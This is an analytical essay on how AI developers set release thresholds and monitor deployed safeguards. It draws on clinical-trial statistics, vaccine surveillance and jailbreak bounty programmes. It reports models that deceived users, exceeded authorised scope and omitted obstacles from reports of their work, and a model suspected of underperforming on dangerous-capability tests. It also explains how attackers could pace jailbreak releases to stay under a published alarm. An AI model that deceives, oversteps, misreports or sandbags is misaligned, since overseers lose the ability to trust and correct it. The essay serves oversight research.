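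### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standards. It had planned to launch the model in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed the decision.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users.

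Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much overstepping to tolerate in return for more persistence. A developer can settle this kind of question in advance by setting a pass mark.

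If OpenAI had such a pass mark, it did not disclose it when it explained the decision. Jain named the model's failings, but the remarks that Rai and Digital Trends reported include no score and no passing level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than four weeks earlier, has sections on whether the previous model obeyed restrictions, respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. From these, outsiders could guess which kinds of tests GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on, but not how far it fell short.

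OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI by then described the decision as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

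That sounds similar to one of the faults that had kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The omissions may have been less serious, and OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both models, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not published its threshold.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind also relies on judgement before release. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of the company's framework, which covers more kinds of risk and refines how the company assesses them. Version 3.0 sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk manageable, before it launches the model externally. If the case is not good enough, the company must delay the launch. The framework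 sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum answer rate, on the remaining risk.

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone cause them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to July 2025. Meta treats a model as high risk if it would provide significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, though it gives no number for "significant". It treats a model as critical risk if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario. Meta undertakes not to release a high-risk model, and to stop developing a critical-risk one, until it has reduced the risk.

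A check before release is particularly important for Meta because it has published the weights of many of its models. Once other people have copies, Meta cannot withdraw them or add a better classifier.

| Developer | Quantity | Number | When it applies | If the developer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | Share of restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Below 1 in 20 | Condition of deployment | No deployment, by implication |
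| xAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 1 in 2 | Condition of deployment | No deployment, by implication |
| xAI, since June 2026 | Remaining risk of each type | None published | Before release, with a full assessment at least yearly | No release until xAI judges the risk acceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Risk remaining after safeguards | None | Before deployment | No deployment until safeguards are sufficient |
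| OpenAI, research monitoring | Time to rule out a serious alert | 30 minutes | During training and testing | Staff should pause the activity |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Risk remaining at a critical capability level | None | Before external launch | Launch waits |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | None | During development and before release | No release, or a halt to development |

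None of these standards limits how often a public product may be open to a jailbreak. Anthropic's figure of one day in five to ten addresses this, but only as an expectation. The other developers mostly decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and have published much less about what would show that it is still safe enough afterwards.

### Numbers or judgement

Numbers make it easier to catch a developer breaking a commitment. AI Lab Watch could object to xAI's treatment of Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI had put "less than 1 out of 2" in writing. Under the June 2026 framework, xAI could give the same explanation without contradicting anything it had published. Changes to a number are also easy to see. Anyone who compares xAI's frameworks can see that xAI removed the 1-in-20 limit, whereas OpenAI could change what it considers sufficient without changing its published text.

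According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. xAI's latest framework borrows much of the code's vocabulary but has fewer measurable thresholds than the version it replaced.

The main argument against numerical thresholds is that developers may improve the score without reducing the risk. xAI trained the model, helped write the test questions and chose the pass mark. SecureBio helped xAI identify the topics its filters should block and develop the test questions, so a dangerous topic that SecureBio overlooked could be missing from both the filters and the test. A developer can also choose a limit that is easy to meet. A model that is dishonest in 49% of MASK's cases would meet xAI's limit, which helps explain why AI Lab Watch called xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless".

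Fixed thresholds are less reliable when models can recognise tests. According to Zvi, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He suspects, on indirect evidence, that the newer model performed below its real ability on some tests of dangerous capabilities, but he leaves open whether this was deliberate. A model could also behave more safely in tests than in use. Evaluators who suspect this can discount a good score, but a rule that approves any model below 5% doesn't allow for this.

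Developers who rely on judgement can also respond to failures for which nobody set a threshold. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its authorised scope, which neither of xAI's old limits covered. OpenAI's standard did constrain it, since the company gave up a planned launch. But only OpenAI could decide that the model had failed. If it had released the model in October, outsiders would have had no threshold they could use to show that the release was a mistake.

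A developer could get most of the benefits of both a numerical threshold and judgement by making the threshold a necessary but not sufficient condition for release. Judgement could then make the decision stricter but never more lenient. xAI's "overall judgment" has no such restriction. The threshold would still have to be based on a measure relevant to harm. An answer rate obtained by skilled testers who adapt to refusals would be much more useful than one based on a fixed list of questions.

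A prespecified threshold would have required OpenAI to publish, before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, how often a model may exceed its authorised scope. The company could still have rejected the model for other reasons, and outsiders could have checked GPT-6.2 Astra against the same limit.

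## How much evidence shows that a threshold is met

A developer that publishes a limit also has to decide how much evidence counts as meeting it. The developer most hopes for a long stretch without jailbreaks, which is good news but proves less than most people would guess. A developer that sets no rules beforehand can often find such a stretch even when its safeguards are poor.

### What a quiet period proves

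Suppose that a developer watches a system for D days, would notice every jailbreak that counts, and sees none. If jailbreaks appear at random at an average rate of r per day, as the exposure formula assumes, the chance of seeing none in D days is exp(−rD). The higher the rate, the less likely so long a silence becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

exp(−rD) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ D ≈ 3 ÷ D

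If a system goes 270 days, or about nine months, without a jailbreak, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its jailbreak rate at 3 ÷ 270 per day, or one every 90 days. A system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of going that long without one. The true rate could still be one per 90 days or close to zero, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

How much exposure this allows depends on how long repairs take. If each jailbreak stays open for five days on average, one every 90 days produces an exposure fraction of about 5%, which is below Anthropic's figure of 10% to 20%. If each stays open for 30 days, the fraction is about 28%, so nine quiet months would not show that the system meets even the looser limit. The quiet period doesn't show which case applies, because a developer with no jailbreaks to fix has not measured how long it takes to fix one.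 The developer has to get the repair time from earlier incidents or from drills.

To show that exposure is within a limit, the quiet period has to be about three times as long as the average gap that the limit allows:

| Average time open | Quiet days needed to show exposure below 20% | Quiet days needed to show exposure below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13 | 28 |
| 5 days | 67 | 142 |
| 10 days | 134 | 284 |
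| 30 days | 403 | 853 |

A developer that repairs jailbreaks slowly might therefore need more than two years without a reported jailbreak, by which time it will probably have replaced both the model and the classifiers. Those replacements would undermine the calculation, which assumes a constant rate. If the developer retrained its classifier on day 200 of the 270, only the last 70 days apply to the current classifier, and they show only that the rate is below about one jailbreak every 23 days.

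The bound is also sensitive to borderline cases. If a developer finds one jailbreak in 270 days instead of none, the bound rises from one jailbreak every 90 days to one every 57. With three, it rises to one every 35. If the only jailbreak found is a doubtful case, ruling that it was not effective enough to count would lower the bound by more than a third, so the developer should set the test for effectiveness before the period begins.

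### Jailbreaks that nobody notices

If the developer catches only a share q of the jailbreaks, a quiet period of D days limits only the rate of jailbreaks the developer would have caught. The upper bound on the total rate is then 3 ÷ (qD). When q is one half, 270 days without a detected jailbreak show only that the total rate is below one every 45 days. At that rate, the developer would have missed an average of three jailbreaks during those 270 days.

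A missed jailbreak stays open until someone reports it or a routine update happens to close it, and this delay is a bigger problem than the doubled bound. At the bound, missed jailbreaks appear once every 90 days. If each stays open for 60 days on average, they alone would leave the system exposed 49% of the time in the long run. With perfect detection and five-day repairs, the same quiet record implied exposure of at most about 5%.

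Estimating q is hard because no one has a list of the undetected jailbreaks. A developer could plant harmless decoys in the places its staff watch and count how many the staff find. Even if they found all 20 decoys, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning that applies to quiet days. Decoys are probably also easier to find than jailbreaks that an attacker has carefully hidden, which would make the estimate too favourable.

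### Looking at the record more than once

The 5% in these calculations applies to one look at the record, at a time fixed in advance. Periodic review involves many looks, and medical statisticians have long known that testing at the 5% level at each look raises the overall error rate. Researchers running a clinical trial often check the results while patients are still enrolling. If two treatments work equally well, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which here means finding a difference between them.

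Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe analysed repeated tests on accumulating data in 1969. According to a table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, researchers who run each test at the 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm after five looks. The chance is 19% after ten looks, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials and also got about 14% for five looks. If each look used entirely new data, the chance after ten looks would be 40%. A developer that tested its accumulated record every week at the 5% level would have roughly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm within a year.

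False reassurance is the more tempting mistake for a company with a product to sell. Suppose jailbreaks appear once every 22 days on average and take five days to repair, which puts the system right at the 20% limit. Any particular 66-day period has a 5% chance of containing no jailbreak, but the chance that a year includes at least one such period is about 57%. A developer that can choose when to announce its success could truthfully report that period, and the rule of three would seem to support the claim that the system is within the limit.

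The usual way to limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data is to fix the number of looks and require stronger evidence at each one. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson with explaining this in terms that ordinary clinicians could use. With ten looks, researchers can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by testing at the 1.07% level each time. McPherson also wanted researchers to write the number and timing of the looks into the trial's protocol.

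The significance level need not be the same at each look. Under one widely used scheme, described by Skovlund, the first of five looks requires a result that chance would produce only 0.0005% of the time, while the last uses 4.17%, close to the usual 5%. An early stop is therefore very unlikely unless the difference is enormous. This suits a trial in which early results are unreliable, but it would suit safety monitoring less well, because a safeguard that fails in the first month needs attention right away.

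A rigid timetable also causes trouble when something unexpected happens between reviews. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a more flexible method called alpha spending. Researchers decide beforehand how quickly they will use up alpha, the permitted false-alarm rate, as data accumulate, and can then analyze the data whenever they need to. The idea came from a heart-attack trial with 3,837 patients, which its monitoring board stopped after the sixth of seven planned analyses. The board had met when members' calendars allowed, although the statistical method assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. A later trial of heart-rhythm drugs used alpha spending and stopped because of unexpected harm, with less than 10% of the expected events recorded.

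An AI developer could use the same method to allow an extra review after an incident, but it might time its reviews to get the answer it wanted. DeMets and Lan report that someone trying hard to abuse the method could double the error rate, but that the most common spending rules allow little abuse of this kind.

### A test that can stop on any day

In a sequential test, the developer updates the evidence continuously and follows rules set at the start for when to stop and what to conclude. Abraham Wald published the best-known version in 1945. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used it to check production during the Second World War.

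To apply it to jailbreaks, a developer first chooses a rate that it considers acceptable and one that it considers unacceptable. Take one every 90 days as acceptable and one every 22 days as unacceptable, and allow a 5% chance of error in each direction. The developer then keeps a score of how much better the record fits the unacceptable rate than the acceptable one:

score = n × ln(90 ÷ 22) − t × (1/22 − 1/90)

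Here n is the number of jailbreaks and t is the number of days since the test began. Each jailbreak adds about 1.41 to the score, and each day subtracts about 0.034. The developer accepts the system if the score falls to −2.94 and raises the alarm if it reaches +2.94. Those limits come from the permitted errors, since ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) is 2.94.

In days, the rules are simple enough to publish:

| Jailbreaks since the test began | Accept the system on day | Raise the alarm if the latest jailbreak arrives by day |
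|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | Not possible |
| 1 | 127 | Not possible |
| 2 | 168 | Not possible |
| 3 | 209 | 37 |
| 4 | 250 | 78 |

A system with no jailbreaks passes after about 86 days, and each jailbreak adds about 41 days. Three jailbreaks within about 37 days of the start trigger the alarm.

The 86 days are far fewer than the 270 in the earlier example because the conclusion is weaker. After 270 quiet days, the developer can reject every rate above one in 90 days, but after 86 it can reject only rates of one in 22 days or higher, and a rate of one in 40 would still be quite plausible. The test takes 20 days longer than the 66 that the rule of three would need to reject one in 22, because it lets the developer stop on any day without pushing the error rate above 5%.

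A system with the acceptable jailbreak rate has only a 39% chance of getting through the first 86 days without a jailbreak, and its test lasts about five months on average. At the unacceptable rate, the test usually raises an alarm sooner, after about three and a half months, but roughly five jailbreaks will have appeared by then. If the developer detects only half of all jailbreaks, every waiting time for acceptance doubles, so a system with no detected jailbreaks needs 171 days to pass instead of 86.

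Few clinical trials use Wald's test. *Trial Sequential Analysis* suggests that this may be because the test can continue indefinitely when the truth lies between the two rates. In the jailbreak example, the test is slowest when the true rate is about one every 41 days, taking about seven months on average and sometimes much longer. A developer could set a maximum length, but it would also have to decide beforehand how to treat a test that ends undecided. Under Anthropic's Monitoring criterion, an undecided test should count as a failure, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

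### Control charts

Wald's test ends once the developer accepts the system, but the system stays in service and may get worse. A control chart can track it by plotting a measure of performance over time, with a limit that triggers an investigation when crossed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that designers try to detect important changes as quickly as they can while keeping false alarms below a rate chosen in advance.

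The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, suits jailbreaks well. It uses the same score as Wald's test but never lets it fall below zero. Without that floor, a year with few jailbreaks would push the score so low that a sudden run of them might take months to bring it back up. With the floor and an alarm at 2.94, three jailbreaks within 37 days raise the alarm whenever they occur. At a steady rate of one jailbreak every 90 days, the chart gives a false alarm about once every four years. If the rate jumps to one every 22 days, the chart raises the alarm after about three months on average. A lower alarm limit would shorten that delay but produce more false alarms.

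Hospitals can run these charts on records they already keep. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, built one to track low Apgar scores, which are quick ratings of a baby's condition after birth. They calculated normal rates from births between 2001 and 2004, then monitored births in 2005 with a chart designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. An AI developer launching a new kind of safeguard has no such baseline, so it has to choose its acceptable rate by judgement.

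### Monitoring vaccines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with healthcare organisations, has been used for prespecified review on a large scale. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) describes how researchers used it to check 23 serious outcomes every week among about 10 million members of eight health plans. They compared people in the first 21 days after a dose with similar people who, on the same calendar day, were 22 to 42 days past a dose. A difference counted as a signal only if chance would produce it less than 0.48% of the time. The researchers had chosen this figure to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% over two years of weekly analyses.

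By late June 2021, the system had covered 11.8 million doses, and no outcome had met the requirement for a signal, though the researchers noted that many of their estimates were still imprecise. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) report that later studies with the same system did find signals. These included myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in younger adults who had received mRNA vaccines, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in people who had received the Janssen vaccine.

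The Guillain-Barré case shows how a test can miss an increase in harm because it has too little data. In the three weeks after a Janssen dose, people developed the syndrome at a rate of about 35 per 100,000 person-years, compared with a normal rate of one or two. But the Datalink had recorded only about 467,000 Janssen doses and 11 confirmed cases, and the main weekly comparison never met the criterion for a signal. Other comparisons made the increase clear, and voluntary reports had already led the US regulator to add a warning in July 2021. A developer should therefore publish how likely its test is to detect a serious deterioration, as well as how often it would raise a false alarm.

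According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, doctors' case reports from Israel and the United States also revealed the myocarditis problem first, and the preplanned analyses then supported it. A developer that investigated a credible report only after its chart crossed the threshold would be ignoring its fastest source of warning.

Formal tests can still detect harm sooner where nobody had been running them. Jeong and colleagues applied a monthly sequential test to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people in South Korea. It produced a signal for myocarditis for September 2021, more than five months before the Korean authorities recognised the link with vaccination in March 2022. To check the method, they also tested for an intestinal condition with no known connection to vaccines, and the test correctly gave no signal.

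The five months are probably an overestimate. Jeong and colleagues ran the test retrospectively on insurance records that can take three to six months to become available, though they adjusted for delays in the data. They also acknowledge that news from abroad about myocarditis may have made Korean doctors quicker to diagnose it. A signal is a reason to investigate, and researchers who use such tests present it that way. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, which used a similar test on 15 outcomes in US children, describes comparison with historical rates as a "rapid screening method" with limited control for other causes.

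### Monitoring a clinical algorithm

Medical algorithms affect the evidence used to monitor them, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with vaccines. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using simulated data and a hypothetical algorithm that predicts which surgical patients will feel sick after an anaesthetic. Doctors use the prediction to decide who gets anti-nausea drugs, so the untreated patients are mostly at low risk. Among them, the algorithm's predictions that a patient won't feel sick look more accurate than they would be across all patients.

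Feng and colleagues simulated a rise in the risk of sickness for 40% of patients at time point 500. They compared several CUSUM charts, each designed to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 time points. The chart that used the observed outcomes without correcting for the doctors' decisions performed poorly. Charts that made this correction did better, and the most sensitive ones tested for overconfident predictions within subgroups of patients instead of tracking average accuracy. Assigning treatment partly at random prevents the bias that the doctors' decisions introduce, but it sped up detection in only some of the cases they tried.

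AI safeguards create the same kind of bias. If a developer bans everyone who triggers its classifier several times, it never sees what those people would have tried next, and the remaining traffic looks safer than it would with the classifier alone. This bias is harder to correct than in a hospital. A hospital may be willing to assign anti-nausea drugs at random, since nausea after surgery is rarely dangerous, but a developer can hardly turn off its protection against biological weapons for a random sample of users.

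### Attackers, hidden events and rare catastrophes

Attackers can read a published threshold and adjust to it, whereas publishing a threshold for side effects does not change how common they are. If a developer announces that three public jailbreaks within 37 days will trigger an alarm, someone who has found three can release them two months apart. A long period without public jailbreaks is also much weaker evidence of safety if people spent that time developing a better method. It would be prudent to restart the count whenever a new family of jailbreaks appears, even if the first example fails against the developer's own system.

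People who become seriously ill after a vaccine also usually seek treatment, and the hospital records it, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon has every reason to avoid leaving a record that the developer would recognise. The share of jailbreaks that the developer catches may also change over time, as the share of myocarditis cases diagnosed in Korea may have done after the news from abroad. Even if the safeguards stay the same, the count can rise when a well-publicised jailbreak leads more people to look for others and report them, and fall when public interest fades.

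Vaccine monitoring also works because researchers can count the harm itself, since even rare harms occur often enough among millions of people. A catastrophic biological attack, however, might be the first serious misuse of a model that anyone sees, with no smaller attacks beforehand. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 years without an attack to show from the absence of attacks alone that the yearly chance of one is below 1%.

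## What jailbreak bounties measure

If no catastrophes have occurred, a developer can instead pay people to attempt jailbreaks and count the jailbreaks they find. These bounties can also measure quantities that could be used in an operating threshold, such as how long a jailbreak takes to find and how good the resulting answers are. All of these measurements depend on who takes part and how much they are paid, as well as on the safeguards.

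### From application to payment

Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers to find security flaws. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

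Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced public model, with the same classifiers as the live service. Anthropic gives them eight harmful questions about biology and asks them to extract informative answers. Anthropic can watch their attempts and use them as training data.

Grading is automatic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader built for an early study. The researchers collected answers to each question from a model without safeguards and listed the key facts those answers usually contained. A language model then checked how many of these facts appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

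Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that get the model to answer more questions, because it mainly wants to find universal jailbreaks. It also pays smaller sums for partial successes, which encourages more people to take part.

The top payment has changed several times. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Safeguards Report of May 2025 gave a range of $1,500 to $26,000. By February 2026 the maximum was $45,000, but the public terms dated 16 March 2026 list a maximum of $35,000. Anthropic may have lowered the maximum, or the higher figure may have applied to one of the special campaigns it sometimes runs within the programme. In February 2026, Anthropic also reported an average of more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

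### Two early tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Participants tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. No report answered more than five in full detail.

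Only about 183 of those invited were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. They describe it as over 3,000 hours, but their mean estimate was 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The mean is about 26 hours per active participant. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's users, which made it far too strict to sell.

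In early 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question but only four completed all eight. It estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. Even people who had completed seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one.

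The average active participant in the invited study therefore spent less time than the fastest of the four who later succeeded. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different questions, but the invited study may have found no universal jailbreak partly because most people stopped too soon. The same doubt applies to any claim that gives only the total hours. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that governments and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three thousand hours could mean 100 people working 30 hours each or 30 people working 100 hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, only the group of 30 had a realistic chance of finding one.

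The 50-hour average has the opposite fault, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. If ten people work for 50 hours each and one succeeds, the successful person took 50 hours, but the group spent 500 hours per success. An attacker of ordinary skill should expect to need closer to 500 hours, while an exceptional one might need only 50. A threshold stated in hours has to specify whether it counts only the successful attacker's time or the whole group's time per success.

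In both tests, the grader told participants which answers were good enough, which is help that real attackers would lack. Answering the sixth question in the public challenge took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice trying to make a weapon can't easily tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one, so the measured hours may understate a real attacker's work. The choice of questions could also make the estimate too high or too low. In the invited study, only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, but more than 30 answered the easiest. If an attacker's questions resemble the easy ones, the safeguards are weaker than the overall result suggests.

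None of these participants attacked the classifiers that Anthropic switched on in May 2025. Those classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to refuse fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. Anthropic replayed successful attacks from earlier bounty testing against a release candidate, which blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the older system. This is mildly reassuring, but the attackers had adapted to the older system and had no chance to adapt to the new one. Anthropic has since generally run a dedicated bounty before significantly changing its classifiers, which is a much better test.

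### Comparing versions of the classifiers

A bounty can also show whether safeguards are improving. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Time to find |
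|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| A cheap screen followed by a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average; none answered all eight |
| Production version, which screens using the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours; it did not answer all eight |

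The estimate that the production version is nearly four times as strong as the oldest one depends on a single jailbreak. If the two were equally strong, participants would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the newer designs are better as a group is much stronger, because together they had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries.

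The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two versions, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top payment to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with their marking schemes. The improvement is more impressive because better pay and preparation should have made jailbreaks easier to find, but the new questions may have been harder. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to the old or new classifiers during the same campaign. Differences in skill, pay and questions would then mostly cancel out.

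Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, but the person who found its only high-risk jailbreak reported 30 hours of work. Anthropic could truthfully give either number as the time needed to find one, though the first is nearly 60 times the second.

The third version in the table is the best evidence of what a bounty can miss. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The system would therefore have met a threshold that required no universal jailbreaks from the bounty, even though it had them.

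### How good the answers are

In the public challenge, passing answers scored 59% to 75% of the unguarded model's average on seven of the eight questions. On the other question, they scored 4.8 points, compared with 4.4 for the unguarded model.

These scores are a weaker measure of the jailbreaks than they seem. On six of the eight questions, the average passing answer was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, as Anthropic acknowledged, so nobody knows how much detail they could have extracted if they had kept going. The pass marks ranged from 42% to 91% of the unguarded model's average. If Anthropic had set them higher, the jailbreaks that still passed would have looked more harmful, and there would probably have been fewer of them.

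Cunningham and colleagues later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail. This gives participants some reason to continue, though perhaps not much if the extra detail takes many hours to get. They also measured quality separately by applying two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, where guessing among four options would get 25%. An attacker would choose the jailbreak that reduces answer quality the least, so a threshold should limit the quality of the best answers that testers can get.

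A high score can also exaggerate the danger. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports in their study mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and they believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's. An expert would have to check the best reports by hand before a developer could rely on the score.

### What counts as a jailbreak

One report in the invited study initially appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a threshold for a deployed system should include such errors because an attacker would still benefit from them. In May 2025, Anthropic said it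 would treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

In 2026, after making Claude Fable 5 available again, Anthropic invited researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne and published a draft scale for rating their severity. The announcement does not mention payment. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level if they think it is too low for the risk, but may not lower it.

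A similar scale for biology would let a developer set a separate limit for each level of severity, but two of the draft's rules would need changing. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores zero for availability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense for judging how urgently a jailbreak needs fixing, but it would make the safeguards look stronger only because participants had signed non-disclosure agreements. The draft also compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the jailbreak's severity level can fall when other companies release more capable models. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem.

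A bounty also covers only the system that participants can reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Bounty participants attacked a copy that had classifiers, so they could not have discovered the gap.

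### Why few reports are hard to interpret

The number of reports that a developer receives is a product of four terms:

reports per month = active participants × hours each × finds per hour × share reported

In a jailbreak bounty, only the number of jailbreaks found per hour of work measures how strong the safeguards are. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people each work ten hours a month, that finding a universal jailbreak takes 2,000 hours on average, and that participants report everything they find. The developer will receive an average of one report every two months. If half the participants leave, it will receive one every four months. Reports will also halve if everyone stays but works half as long or keeps half their finds secret. The developer would prefer to believe that the safeguards had become twice as strong, which would also halve the reports.

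Anthropic has published an average of more than 100 active participants a month, but it would also need to publish their total hours for outsiders to judge whether a month with few or no successful jailbreaks is evidence of strong safeguards. It would also have to keep its definition of "active" fixed. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people might have joined for the free access. Without such a rule, a developer could make its safeguards look stronger by admitting people who never seriously tried to break them.

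The number of reports per active participant is easier to calculate than finds per hour, but it depends on how the developer divides the prize money. The invited study produced about 0.6 reports per active participant, many of them describing partial successes. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions and raised them for universal ones. This change would probably reduce the number of reports even if the classifiers had not changed. A threshold should therefore count universal jailbreaks separately.

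### When a jailbreak is worth more elsewhere

Some participants may find a jailbreak and decide not to report it. In May 2025, Anthropic calculated that its top payment of $26,000 was worth $520 an hour to a skilled person who needed 50 hours. That rate applies only if the person succeeds. In the invited study, participants earned about $92,000 in bounties for an estimated 4,720 hours, or roughly $20 an hour. The study's top payment was lower and nobody won it in full, so the current programme may pay better on average. Even so, many skilled people could earn more from ordinary work, and those who stay may be unusually motivated or have few alternatives.

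Someone who has a working jailbreak can choose between the bounty and any other offer, and the hours spent finding it no longer matter. If the bounty pays $45,000 and a criminal offers $60,000 for exclusive use, a seller who cares only about money won't report the jailbreak. An offer below the bounty might still tempt someone who worries that Anthropic will reject the report, since the company has discretion over what qualifies. Someone who wants public recognition might avoid a programme that forbids publication. An attacker who finds a jailbreak for personal use has no reason to report it for any amount a bounty is likely to pay.

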